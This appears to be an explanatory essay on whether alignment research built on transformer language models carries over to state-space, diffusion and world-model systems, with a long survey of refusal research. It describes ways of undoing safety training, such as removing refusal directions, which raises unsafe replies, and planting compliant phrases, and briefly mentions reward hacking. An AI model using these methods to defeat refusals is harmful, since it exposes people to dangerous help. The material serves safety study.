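# How much alignment expertise would survive a shift away from transformer language models

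## What alignment researchers know about today's models, and what could replace them

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Most of what its researchers know comes from studying one kind of system, the transformer language model, which writes text one small piece at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on what goes on inside models, found that researchers had developed and tested their methods mostly on models of this kind. Expectations formed on one kind of system may fail on another. This worry was fairly abstract until recently, but in 2026 companies have been selling or giving away language models that write in a different way, services that keep training a model on its customers' data, and systems that learn to predict what happens next in a physical scene.

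### How developers make and run a transformer language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every vector take in information from the tokens before it, and a small neural network then processes each vector separately. After the last layer, the model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. All of these computations depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly one unit of the network influences another.

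Developers set the weights in two stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights over an enormous body of text, most of it by human writers, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ, training lowers the sum, over every position t, of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). The resulting model continues documents well but answers questions poorly. Post-training turns it into an assistant. People or other models score its replies, and developers shift the weights towards replies that score well, including refusals of harmful requests. Much post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the score depends on results such as a finished piece of code. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian news report on the newest unreleased models, notes that if the score doesn't capture what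 the researchers want, a model can do well on the test and still not behave as they expected.

The model writes a reply one token at a time. It computes probabilities for the next token, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, and the model runs again on the text with that token added. In the basic version, a 500-token reply takes 500 runs. Many recent models write a long stretch of reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and they write it the same way.

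The weights of today's language models stay fixed after release, even if a user tells the model that it did well, as *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, explains. New information from a conversation is held in the context window, the text that the model can take in at one time, and is gone when the conversation ends. The window can be large, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an online essay from early 2026, estimates that 128,000 tokens amount to a 300-page book.

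Developers freeze a model's weights partly because training on new material tends to overwrite what the network has already learned, which is spread across all the weights. Researchers call this problem catastrophic forgetting. Customers also like frozen weights, because they expect a model that worked yesterday to work today. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, the company's architect Gabe Goodhart said, "Modern AI relies on static weights to build trust."

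### Facts, intuitions and habits of mind

Someone who works with such systems for a few years learns many facts about particular models, for instance that one version miscounts dates or that a certain phrasing gets round another's refusals. These facts become outdated whether or not the underlying technology changes, and researchers have to measure again after each release. Exame reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026 and six days later began adding a second version of Sol, meant for everyday conversation, to ChatGPT.

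Researchers' intuitions last longer than the facts they know. An intuition is a quick expectation of how a system will behave, learned from working with similar systems. For example, a researcher may expect the opening words of a reply to largely fix the rest, or a new conversation to start from the same point as the last one. Researchers rely on these expectations, without looking them up, to judge which experiments are worth running and which results are suspicious, so a wrong intuition probably does more damage than a wrong fact.

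A habit of mind is a way of questioning or checking that a researcher applies to any system, such as asking whether a high score really came from the ability under test, or trying the dull explanation before the exciting one. Habits of mind and intuitions are not always easy to tell apart, because some rules that sound like general good practice are really intuitions about a particular kind of model. "Read the chain of thought first", for example, only helps with a model that writes one. Researchers also accumulate tools and code, which affect how quickly they can restart work on a new system but are separate from what they know.

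### The premise test

Each intuition about alignment depends on some property of today's models. Researchers can test an intuition by writing down that property and asking which changes in how developers build frontier AI would remove it. Three such changes are under serious discussion. The first is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after release. The second is architectures that replace the transformer or its way of generating text. The third is world-model agents, which predict the results of possible actions and choose the plan whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

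Five premises carry most of the weight:

1. **The model writes text from left to right.** Each token depends on the ones before it and on none after it, and the model cannot go back and change a token.
2. **Long reasoning passes through readable text.** One run through the layers allows only so many steps of computation in a row, and a longer chain has to go by way of tokens that people can read. (Researchers call the longest chain that avoids readable text the opaque serial depth.)
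3. **The model first learned to predict human writing.** Human concepts, and human ways of talking, were in it before any post-training began.
4. **Its weights stay fixed after release.** The model that testers examined is the model that people use.
5. **It takes requests and reports on itself in language.** A researcher can ask it for something, and can ask it why it did something else.

When the premise behind an intuition disappears, there are four possible outcomes. The mildest is that the intuition holds unchanged because it never really depended on the premise. It may also hold after re-measurement. In that case the pattern remains, but in a different place or at a different strength, and researchers have to find it again, often by rerunning the old experiment on the new system. Something similar has happened with interpretability methods, which Barez and colleagues describe as adapted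 to state-space models "with varying success".

An intuition can also reverse, so that the opposite becomes the better guess. When a left-to-right model gives an answer and then an explanation, the text of the explanation cannot have influenced the answer. A diffusion language model fills in a whole block of text over several passes, in any order, so a sentence near the end may settle early and shape the answer above it. Finally, an intuition may no longer apply to anything. Researchers have a fair idea of how assistants respond to rude users, but that knowledge doesn't apply to a system that has no users and writes no words. This last outcome is easy to miss because no experiment will contradict the intuition.

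Many studies assume that the probabilities for the next token show whether a model will go along with a request. Barez and colleagues note that much current work on models' internals treats that token, such as a "yes" or a "no", as the sign of the model's behaviour. This relies on the model writing from left to right, so that the next token constrains everything after it. The assumption still holds under continual learning, since new training may change which word comes first but some word still does. It fails for diffusion language models, which change many positions together and so have no single next token for the rest to follow.

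So the expectation should not survive unchanged in a diffusion model, but only an experiment can show what would happen to it. The "yes" may settle in an early pass, where a researcher who knows where to look could read it much as before. The expectation would then count as holding after re-measurement. Or the whole block may settle at once, leaving no early sign to read. No experiment is needed for a world-model agent that outputs robot arm movements, because the expectation can't apply where there are no words to look at.

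The test depends on someone naming the premise correctly, and it is hard to notice a property shared by every system one has seen. Some intuitions rest on two premises at once. Others rest on finer details that the list of five leaves out, such as attention. Barez and colleagues ask whether models without attention pack several concepts into the same numbers, as researchers think transformers do, but they leave the question open.

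### Continual learning

Continual learning is any learning that happens after a model's release and lasts beyond one conversation, whether in the weights or in stored memory. Learning through stored memory is already common. Chat assistants condense past conversations into a user profile, which is added to the context window at the start of the next one, and coding agents load a file of standing instructions at the start of each session. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes these methods as scaffolding around a frozen model. The weights do stay fixed, but for many products researchers can no longer assume that every conversation starts from the same point.

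Companies have also begun to retrain models in rounds, using data from their use. On 17 November 2026, Microsoft announced what it calls learning loops in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications (Dotson, 2026, *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*). A customer measures an agent's quality, safety, speed and cost, and experts rate records of its work, a feature still in preview. For some models, the customer can also apply reinforcement learning with its own data. Each improved version becomes the baseline for the next round.

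The start-up Trajectory, which Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026) covered in May, works along similar lines. It adapts open models to each business customer, collects the cases where the models fail, and periodically retrains them on those cases. At Decagon, which makes customer-service assistants, the useful failures are the conversations that the assistant had to pass to a human. The models' weights are fixed between versions, like those of any other model, but new versions can follow each other faster. The training material also comes from customers' daily business, and nobody chose it with alignment in mind.

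Some research models rewrite their own weights while they run. Titans, which Google researchers published at the end of 2024, adds a memory module that keeps learning during use. When an input produces a large error signal, the module stores it by making a small update to its own weights. Hope, a later design by the same researchers, has blocks that update at different rates. The largest Titans experiment used 760 million weights, and the largest with the full Hope design used 1.3 billion, both far below frontier scale.

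*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that no frontier model could learn in this way as of early 2026. It also suggests that ordinary chat products may be slow to get this ability, because providers save money by running many users' requests through the same weights together and would lose that saving if every user had separate weights. The news site Transformer reported that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Learning loops and scheduled retraining fall short of that, though the laboratories may well have more than they have announced.

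### Other architectures

A state-space model carries information forward in a recurrent state that it updates with every token, whereas a transformer uses attention to look back over the earlier text. Mamba, the best-known example, learns to select what to keep in the state and what to drop based on its input. This is a drastic change for researchers who study attention, but it has little effect on the five premises. Mamba also learns from human text, writes from left to right, has fixed weights when released and replies in language. The fifth premise, readable reasoning, is in doubt because the state passes from token to token without ever becoming text.

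Diffusion language models change more, and they have got further commercially in the past year. The simplest kind, which Kuleshov (2026) describes first in *How to Build a Diffusion Language Model*, starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes. Their attraction is speed. The start-up Inception launched Mercury 3 in October 2026, and Constantin (2026), in *Inception's Mercury 3*, reports that it generates more than 1,000 tokens a second but warns that the company ran the benchmarks itself.

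Inception claims that its diffusion model Mercury 3 beats GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GLM-5.3 Flash at agentic tasks (multi-step jobs that a model carries out by itself) and runs four to eight times faster. TecnoAndroid's *Mercury 3, Inception promette un LLM fino a 8 volte più veloce* notes that all three competitors are light, fast models. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* described the previous version as the largest diffusion language model ever trained, to the company's knowledge, and as comparable to "cost-optimized" models from the big laboratories. Diffusion has found a market where speed matters, but even Inception does not present it as a rival to the flagship models.

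DiffusionGemma may matter more to researchers, because anyone can download and examine it. According to *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026), it refines blocks of 256 tokens in parallel, gains about 20 tokens with each run of the network, and reaches roughly 1,500 tokens a second on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Its developers converted it from Gemma 4, an ordinary left-to-right model, using less than a tenth of the tokens used in the original training. If that method works for larger models, a laboratory could give up left-to-right writing without training a new model from scratch, and the change could come at short notice.

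### World-model agents

According to *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), a report by the Emirati state news agency WAM, a language model predicts the next word, while a world model predicts what will happen in the next step. PAN 2, which a university institute in Abu Dhabi released on 11 November 2026, takes a starting scene and a written description of an action and produces a video of the likely result. An agent with such a model can try out an action in simulation before taking it.

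The best-known advocate of this route is Yann LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 after about twelve years as its chief AI scientist. Dina (2026), reporting from a July conference in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, wrote that he considers large language models a dead end. His company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion in funding but limited results so far. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), preprints from LeCun's circle in late May showed that current models are still brittle. The Saudi newspaper Okaz, in *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, relayed a TechCrunch report in which co-founder Michael Rabbat said the company was still researching and building. AMI Labs has announced no product plan or date.

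In October the Californian company Odyssey opened a public research preview of Odyssey-3, a world model that generates interactive environments from a description. For each use, the company joins the model to a separate controller that turns its predictions into commands. In the company's own demonstration, reported by Inc. Russia, a controller trained on about two hours of recorded play in Grand Theft Auto V could also play Red Dead Redemption 2 with no further training. The company's headline score of 66.1 on a test of physical understanding came from a single run that picked the best of eight videos for each task. Without that selection, the average over four runs was 63.37. The preview includes the environments but not the robots or game-playing controllers. This is fairly typical at the end of 2026, when the public can mostly use only the part of these systems that predicts, and the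 part that plans and acts remains in demonstrations.

### Where the shifts overlap

The shifts can arrive separately, and each removes different premises. In its pure form, each would do roughly this:

| Premise | Continual learning | State-space model | Diffusion language model | World-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes text from left to right | stays | stays | goes | no text to write |
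| Long reasoning passes through readable text | mostly stays | doubtful | doubtful | goes, since planning runs on predicted states |
| First learned to predict human writing | stays, but later learning may dilute it | stays | stays, as filling in blanks | goes, if it learned from video and actions |
| Weights stay fixed after release | goes, or holds only between updates | stays | stays | stays, unless it also learns in use |
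| Takes requests and reports on itself in language | stays | stays | stays | goes, where the goal is only a cost |

Some real products don't fit neatly into one column. Thakoor reports that DiffusionGemma can still write one token at a time with only a minor loss of quality, so the left-to-right premise holds in only one of its two modes, even though both use the same weights. Inception used customer feedback and production failures to focus the training of Mercury 2.5, which gives a diffusion model a slow form of learning from use.

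World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents a world model pretrained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data. Its developers call it an "autoregressive diffusion transformer". Autoregressive means that it generates each part from the parts before it, so the name combines three categories that people usually treat as alternatives. A model can also depart from the standard transformer design and still be called a transformer. Inkling 2 Mini, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, has a looped transformer architecture, according to a Japanese repost, HeadTopics' *Qwen3.8 27Bより高性能なアメリカ製オープンモデル「Inkling 2 Mini」が公開される*. Looped transformers run the same layers several times, which allows more computation between one readable token and the next.

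Whether a system is still a transformer is therefore a poor guide to which intuitions might no longer hold for it. Diffusion language models often contain a transformer but don't generate text from left to right. Mamba has no standard attention but keeps nearly everything on the list.

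## Refusal in other language-model architectures

Post-training teaches an assistant to decline certain requests, such as for help building a weapon. Refusal is convenient to study because a reader can usually tell from the reply alone whether the model helped. Experiments on transformers have led researchers to expect that the first few tokens of a reply settle whether the model will refuse, and that refusal depends on a single direction in the model's activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. State-space models change how information travels between words, and diffusion language models change the order in which text is written, so together they test both expectations.

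### Two expectations formed on transformers

The expectation about first tokens comes from comparing a model before and after safety training. Qi and co-authors ran both versions over the same harmful replies and measured how far apart their predictions were at each token. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σᵥ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) ),

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the two versions give to token v. It is zero when the versions agree completely and grows as they diverge. According to Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, Qi and co-authors found that safety training had aligned models mainly on the first few tokens of output. They named the pattern shallow alignment.

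The explanation depends on the model writing from left to right. A model that cannot take back a token tends to continue as it began, so "I'm sorry" leads to a refusal and an agreeable opening leads to help. Much of the practical work on refusal followed from this. Attackers tried to make replies open with agreement, and defenders tried to make them open with an apology. *Where to Start Alignment?* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2025) describes both sides as competing for the same few tokens.

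For each token, a transformer keeps a running vector of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. To find a refusal direction in the residual stream, researchers give the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average the vectors for each set, and subtract one average from the other. In 2024, Arditi and co-authors reported that a single direction of this kind controls refusal. When they removed it from the activations, models answered requests they would otherwise decline, and when they added it, models refused more.

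Newer work on transformers has already complicated the single direction. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusing a harmful request with declining a question because the answer is unknowable, for instance because it concerns a person who doesn't exist. They built 213 sets of four matched prompts, with one of each kind and a harmless, answerable counterpart to each. In six models from three transformer families, the two refusal directions had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.)

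The overlap was asymmetric, however. A classifier that Son and colleagues trained on harmful requests recognised unknowable questions with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on unknowable questions recognised harmful requests with only 58% to 63% accuracy, not far above the 50% expected by chance. They conclude that a model first commits to refusing and determines the reason in later layers. A well-informed researcher turning to a new architecture today would therefore expect one dominant refusal direction, with smaller parts specific to each kind of refusal.

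### How a state-space model carries information

A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token for attention to use, so the record grows with the text. Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* that the recurrent state of a state-space model has a fixed size. The state holds as many numbers after 100 tokens as after 100,000, and the model cannot recover anything the state has lost.

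In Mamba, each layer updates its state at token t like this:

hₜ = exp(Δₜ A) · hₜ₋₁ + (Δₜ Bₜ) · xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ · hₜ + D · xₜ

Here xₜ is the layer's input for the current token, hₜ is the state and yₜ is the layer's output. After training, A and D are the same for every token, but the layer computes Δₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ separately for each one, which is why the operation is called a selective scan. Bₜ controls which parts of the token enter the state, and Cₜ controls which parts of the state reach the output.

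The step size Δₜ controls how much the new token changes the state. The entries of A are negative, so when Δₜ is close to zero, exp(Δₜ A) is close to 1 and the old state carries over almost unchanged, with very little added from the new token. When Δₜ is large, the new token largely replaces the old state. The layer then adds yₜ to the residual stream, much as a transformer layer adds the output of attention.

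Like transformers, Mamba generates text from left to right, so there is no obvious reason the expectation about first tokens would fail in it. The refusal direction is less certain to carry over, because researchers found it in networks where attention moves all information between tokens, and it might have been a by-product of attention.

### Carrying a harm probe from a transformer into Mamba

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested this on Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model with 7 billion weights and no attention. Their source models were the transformers Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

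They began with probes, which are simple classifiers that multiply each number in an activation vector by a weight and add up the results. Here, a high total is a sign of a harmful request. The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher total than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect probe scores 1.00, and guessing scores 0.50.

Harmful and harmless prompts often differ in vocabulary, which inflates probe scores. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore also used prompt pairs with the same template and length, on which a classifier using only surface wording scored just 0.54. On these pairs, a probe on the output of Falcon-Mamba's selective scan scored 0.99, and one on the step size Δ scored 0.95. Probes on B and C, the other two quantities that the layer computes for each token, scored 0.79 and 0.78. So Falcon-Mamba represents harm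 in a form that a linear probe can read.

The next question was whether it is the same representation as the transformer's. Llama and Falcon-Mamba both use vectors of 4,096 numbers, but nothing makes the 200th number mean the same thing in both. Without any conversion, the refusal direction of one model was almost at right angles to the other's, with a cosine of 0.01. Bosco and Srinivasan ran the same prompts through both models, rescaled each of the numbers to a common spread, and looked for the rotation that best laid one set of vectors over the other. In symbols, they chose the matrix R that minimises

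‖R Xₛ − Xₜ‖, subject to RᵀR = I,

where Xₛ and Xₜ hold the source and target activations for the same prompts. The condition RᵀR = I lets R turn or mirror the whole space but not stretch it, so every distance and angle stays the same. It works like turning one street map until it lies over another of the same city, which only succeeds if the two maps have the same layout.

Bosco and Srinivasan then rotated Llama's probe with the rotation R and applied it to Falcon-Mamba without further training. It separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 1.00, equal to a probe trained on Falcon-Mamba itself. Because both scores were perfect, they made the test harder by leaving out one category of request at a time when fitting the probes and the rotation. On the hardest category, discrimination, Falcon-Mamba's own probe fell to 0.78 and the rotated probe to 0.75. The two probes' scores had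 a correlation of 0.99 across all eight categories. When they fitted the rotation on mismatched pairs, pairing Llama's activation for one prompt with Falcon-Mamba's for another, the rotated probe dropped to 0.33, worse than guessing.

Bosco and Srinivasan argue that a rotation, unlike a more flexible map, cannot create a refusal direction that the target model lacks. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a rotation can map any direction onto any other, and they fitted theirs on prompts that were half harmful and half harmless, so it could have learned to align exactly that contrast. The held-out categories are better evidence. The rotation was not fitted on those kinds of harm, yet their order of difficulty was the same for the transported probe as for the native one. Fitting the rotation on ordinary, harmless text would be a stricter test.

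A probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it, so Bosco and Srinivasan removed the transported direction from the target's activations and counted how often harmful requests then received unsafe replies. As a control, they removed a random direction transported by the same kind of map. Besides Falcon-Mamba, they tested RWKV-6, a recurrent network with a different design, and Zamba2, which combines Mamba layers with some attention. All the figures below use Llama as the source.

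| Target model and place | Unsafe replies before | After removing the transported direction | After removing a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba output | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention output | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

In Falcon-Mamba, removing the transported direction had as much effect as removing the model's own, which gave 41.5%. This is strong evidence that the two models share what matters for refusal. The evidence is less clear for RWKV-6, where removing even a random direction undid a third of the refusals, and weak at Zamba2's attention output. Each of these two models also has only one safety-tuned release, so nobody could repeat the test on a sibling model.

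### Where to read the direction

Bosco and Srinivasan's other main finding is that, in Falcon-Mamba, the refusal direction that worked came from a layer's output before it was added to the residual stream, a place they call the write site. The write site is the output of attention in a transformer, of the selective scan in Mamba, and of the part that mixes each token with earlier ones in RWKV-6. A direction estimated in the residual stream, where a transformer researcher would look, mostly failed. Pushing the model along it made the text break down into repetition before the model refused coherently, except within a narrow range of weak pushes.

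They also tested whether it mattered where they pushed. With the direction measured at the write site and a push of fixed size, Falcon-Mamba gave unsafe replies to 6% of a difficult set of harmful requests, whether they pushed at the write site or in the residual stream. So a researcher has to measure the direction in the right place, but can apply it in either. One plausible reason is that the residual stream contains everything earlier layers have added, and a simple difference of averages picks up much of that along with refusal.

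Two smaller results suggest that a probe can detect harm well without locating refusal. Harm can be read very accurately from Δ, but replacing Δ with a constant left Falcon-Mamba's refusal rate about the same (91.7% before and 95.8% after, on only 24 replies). In Codestral-Mamba, a code-writing model with little safety training, a probe read harm at 1.00, but the model rarely refuses, and no push along the direction produced coherent refusals. A model can learn to recognise harm from ordinary text without learning to refuse in post-training.

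All the models in this study also learned from human writing, and most of them are assistants with some training to refuse. The experiment changed how information moves between words and kept nearly everything else the same. Networks trained on similar text and similar refusals may well develop similar representations whatever their architecture. The result therefore shows that the refusal direction doesn't depend on attention, but leaves open whether it depends on human text.

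### Other interpretability methods in state-space models

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) addresses a broader question, of which refusal is one case. Recurrent neural networks, or RNNs, update a state as they read, and include both Mamba and RWKV. Paulo and colleagues took three methods developed on transformers and repeated the original experiments on RNNs as closely as they could.

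The tuned lens is a small translation step, trained separately for each layer, that turns the activations partway through a network into a guess at the next word. It carried over well to Mamba and RWKV, where the guesses improved steadily from layer to layer, as they do in transformers. In Mamba's earliest layers, however, the lens returned the word the model had just read. Mamba uses the same table of numbers to read words in and to write them out, so an activation that has hardly changed since the input still decodes as that word.

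Probes for hidden knowledge also carried over. Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and wrongly when it contained Bob, and trained a probe on the Alice prompts only. On the Bob prompts, the probe recovered the correct answer even though the model gave the wrong one, and its AUROC stayed above 0.70 even on questions harder than those it was trained on. A transformer of similar size trained on the same text behaved similarly.

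Steering gave less consistent results. Researchers steer a model by adding a direction to its activations while it runs, to strengthen or weaken some behaviour. In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights, the largest effect was a change of 0.15 in the probability of the behaviour, compared with 0.2 in the matched transformer. Steering refusal had little or no effect in either model. In larger models, the recurrent network also responded less than the transformer to refusal steering, though its response was steadier across layers. Paulo and colleagues also steered by changing the recurrent state directly, which is impossible in a transformer. This worked but added little to ordinary steering, perhaps because a change in the activations already feeds into the state.

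In 2024 this weak steering looked like a sign that refusal might be harder to control in recurrent models, but Bosco and Srinivasan's results suggest two other explanations. Paulo and colleagues estimated their directions in the residual stream, which later turned out to be the wrong place in Falcon-Mamba. They also made their own assistants from Mamba and RWKV by training them on a general chat dataset, so these models may have had as little refusal to strengthen as Codestral-Mamba. Nobody has shown which explanation is right, but a researcher who attributed the weak steering to the architecture would probably have been misled.

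Sunku Mohan and colleagues used steering to improve performance. In a small Mamba model, they found a sharp change at layer 20, which they interpret as a bottleneck where many kinds of information pass through few channels. Multiplying selected activations there by a constant improved results, and a similar intervention across seven state-space models and six benchmarks gave an average gain of 8.27%. They had to search for the right layer again in each model. In the original model, they selected 668 of the 768 channels, so "bottleneck" may suggest something narrower than what they found.

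Their test of factual knowledge is more relevant to researchers coming from transformers. They disturbed the channels most sensitive to Δ and measured perplexity, which is high when a model gives little probability to the right answer. On questions about which network first broadcast a programme, Mamba's perplexity rose from 44.6 to 220.4. A comparable disturbance to a transformer changed its perplexity little, from 77.1 to 74.4. Mamba seems to keep more of its knowledge in channels that serve many purposes. If so, an edit that is harmless in a transformer could do wide damage in a state-space model, and a researcher used to small, safe edits would need to be more careful there.

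Problems of transfer can arise even among transformers. Barez and colleagues describe one in mixture-of-experts models, which are transformers that send each token to a few of many small sub-networks. Altering an activation in the middle of such a model can change which sub-networks later layers use, making it hard to tell which of the two changes caused the result.

### How a diffusion model writes

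Diffusion language models keep attention but change the order of writing, which is the premise behind the expectation about first tokens. The models in the refusal experiments all use masked diffusion. During training, an algorithm picks a masking rate λ at random between 0 and 1, replaces each token of a text with a blank with probability λ, and adjusts the model to predict the missing tokens. In Jeung and colleagues' notation the training loss is the average of

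−(1/λ) · Σ log q(xᵢ | x_λ),

where the sum runs over the blank positions i, x_λ is the text with its blanks, and q is the probability that the model gives to the right token. Given "The ___ sat on the ___", the model uses the words on both sides of each blank.

The model starts with a row of blanks and predicts a token for every blank at each step. A rule selects some of the predictions to keep, often those with the highest probability. The program fills in those positions and runs the model again on the partly completed text, repeating this over many steps until no blanks remain. In the basic version, a token doesn't change once it is filled in.

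In a transformer, the first tokens the model writes are also the first tokens of the reply. Here they may not be, so a researcher who says that safety training acts on "the first few tokens" has to specify which they mean.

### When the model decides and where

Jeung and colleagues repeated Qi and co-authors' comparison on LLaDA, a family of diffusion models. They had the version without safety training write harmful replies to 150 harmful prompts. They then revealed each reply one token at a time and measured at every step how far the two versions' predictions differed. They revealed the tokens from left to right, in order of confidence, and in random order. In all three cases the difference was large in the earliest steps and then fell quickly. The random order is the most informative, because the first tokens revealed can lie anywhere in the reply, yet the effect of safety training still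 appeared mainly in the early steps.

Part of that fall would probably occur between any two versions of a model. Each revealed token narrows down what can come next, so the two versions' predictions differ less as the reply fills up. Still, the measurements fit the idea that shallow alignment follows the order in which a model generates tokens.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, studied refusal across both generation steps and token positions in two diffusion models, LLaDA (8 billion weights) and Dream (7 billion). Most safe replies began with an apology and a statement that the model couldn't help. In ordinary use, refusal still emerged early in generation and near the start of the reply. The words "sorry" and "can't" most often became the model's top prediction within the first 8% of steps and the first 2% to 8% of positions.

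To separate the two, they placed a short refusal sentence at different points in a blank 128-token reply before the first step, then let the model fill in the rest. They used the versions without safety training, which normally give unsafe replies to most harmful requests. The table gives the share of unsafe replies.

| Model | No planted sentence | At the start | One eighth of the way in | A quarter | Halfway | Three quarters |
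|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA base | 86% | 8% | 17% | 35% | 35% | 42% |
| Dream base | 66% | 11% | 25% | 36% | 49% | 60% |

A refusal at the start of a reply almost eliminates unsafe replies from LLaDA, and one three quarters of the way through still halves them. In a left-to-right model, a late refusal cannot affect the text before it. A late refusal has only a slight effect in Dream, so the strength of this backward influence varies considerably between models.

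Wang and colleagues also tested how the timing of a single refusal word affects safety. At a chosen step, if the model's top prediction for some blank was a refusal word, they fixed that word in place. Fixing the word in the first few steps made the untrained models noticeably safer, but doing it after step 8 had little effect. They call the pattern shallow-step alignment, meaning that the words fixed in the earliest steps most affect whether the reply is safe, even when those words aren't at the beginning of the reply.

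### The claim that middle tokens matter most

A year earlier, Xie and colleagues had concluded instead that the middle of a reply matters more for safety than its beginning, and that developers should train refusals into the middle. Using 100 harmful questions, they planted phrases at the 1st, 40th, 80th, 120th or 160th position in replies from the safety-trained version of LLaDA, and had GPT-4.1 score how harmful the replies were. Replies were more harmful when the phrase came later. When it came at the start, the model often began agreeably and then returned to refusing.

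Wang and colleagues found the opposite on the same model. When they planted one compliant phrase at various positions, it did the most damage at the start and less the later it appeared. The results may conflict because Xie and colleagues used different phrases at different positions. At the start they used phrases that only agreed to help, and in the middle they used phrases that made sense only if the model was already partway through explaining. Phrases of the second sort may do more damage in any position, so their comparison can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of position. Wang and colleagues kept the wording the same, which makes theirs the better test of position.

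Wording may not fully explain the disagreement, because the two groups' results also differ at baseline, before either had changed anything. They used different questions and different judges. One group had GPT-4.1 score replies from 1 to 5 and counted only scores above 3 as harmful, while Wang and colleagues used a classifier that sorts replies into safe and unsafe. A reply that agrees, starts to explain and then stops could count as harmful under one test but not the other.

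Another finding by Xie and colleagues has held up better: although LLaDA is free to write in any order, it mostly fills in a reply from left to right. The average position of new tokens rose almost in a straight line with the step, for harmless and harmful prompts alike. This explains why the old expectation works as well as it does in these models. In a diffusion model that fills in replies in a different order, or refines whole blocks as DiffusionGemma does, early steps could match early positions much less closely. Wang and colleagues say that their conclusions rest largely on plain designs and need checking on more complex ones.

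### Refusals that appear and then fade

In experiments on diffusion models, Wang and colleagues found a failure with no close equivalent in transformers, in which the model predicts a refusal word but doesn't fix it in place. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe replies, a refusal word had at some step been the model's top prediction near the start of the reply, almost as often as in safe replies. The model fixed the word in place in only 4.1% of the unsafe replies, compared with 98% of the safe ones. The refusal word stayed the top prediction for about 21 consecutive steps in safe replies before the model acted on it, and for about 7 in unsafe replies.

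The 98% may be somewhat too high. Wang and colleagues built their list of refusal words automatically, and for Dream it includes "information" and "really", which are common in harmless prose. They filtered out common words using only programming problems, where such words are rare. The difference in how long the signal lasted is harder to attribute to the word list. In a transformer, a researcher can look at the probability of "sorry" for the first token and get a fair idea of what will follow. In a diffusion model, looking at one step would suggest that nearly every harmful request will be refused, so the researcher has to check whether the signal lasts over several steps.

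Wang and colleagues used this to change how the model generates text. If a refusal word stays likely for three steps in a row and outweighs words of agreement, the program fixes it in place. On one set of harmful requests, this lowered the share of unsafe replies from 10% to 5.25% for Dream and from 28.75% to 23.25% for LLaDA, with almost no loss on maths problems. On another set, LLaDA's rate rose slightly, from 1.28% to 1.60%. Fading signals therefore account for some unsafe replies, but most of LLaDA's remained.

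Jeung and colleagues trained diffusion models to fill any blank in harmful text with an end-of-text marker, whatever the step or position. This reduced LLaDA's average share of harmful replies across five tests from 60.2% to 6.8%. Like transformers, state-space and diffusion models give unsafe replies far more often under deliberate attack than in response to plain requests.

### What happened to each expectation

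Re-measurement found the refusal direction in Falcon-Mamba too, but not in the place that work on transformers would have suggested. Bosco and Srinivasan also found that the settings for one model, such as which layers to use and how strongly to intervene, fail on another, even between two Mamba models from the same developer. Measurements from the older model still helped. With between 4 and 64 labelled prompts from the new model, a detector carried over from Llama caught 74.2% of harmful prompts in a category not used to build either detector, while one built from the same few labels alone caught 62.8%, both at a 5% false-alarm rate.

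The experiments included no diffusion models, and Barez and colleagues say that understanding of what happens inside such models is still lacking. So the direction has persisted through one of the two changes, but these experiments don't show whether it would persist through a change to diffusion.

Shallow alignment takes a different form in the diffusion language models of 2025 and 2026. Whether they refuse is still determined early, but mainly in the early denoising steps, with positions at the front of the response having some additional influence. The rule of reading the first token, developed for autoregressive transformers, still roughly works for these models, but its original rationale doesn't apply because they only tend to generate text from left to right.

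Even a model that writes strictly from left to right can open with a refusal and then comply. In one of Bosco and Srinivasan's tests on Falcon-Mamba, 169 of 200 replies opened with refusal wording after the researchers strengthened the direction, and at least 28 of those went on to comply.

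## Chain of thought when reasoning leaves the text

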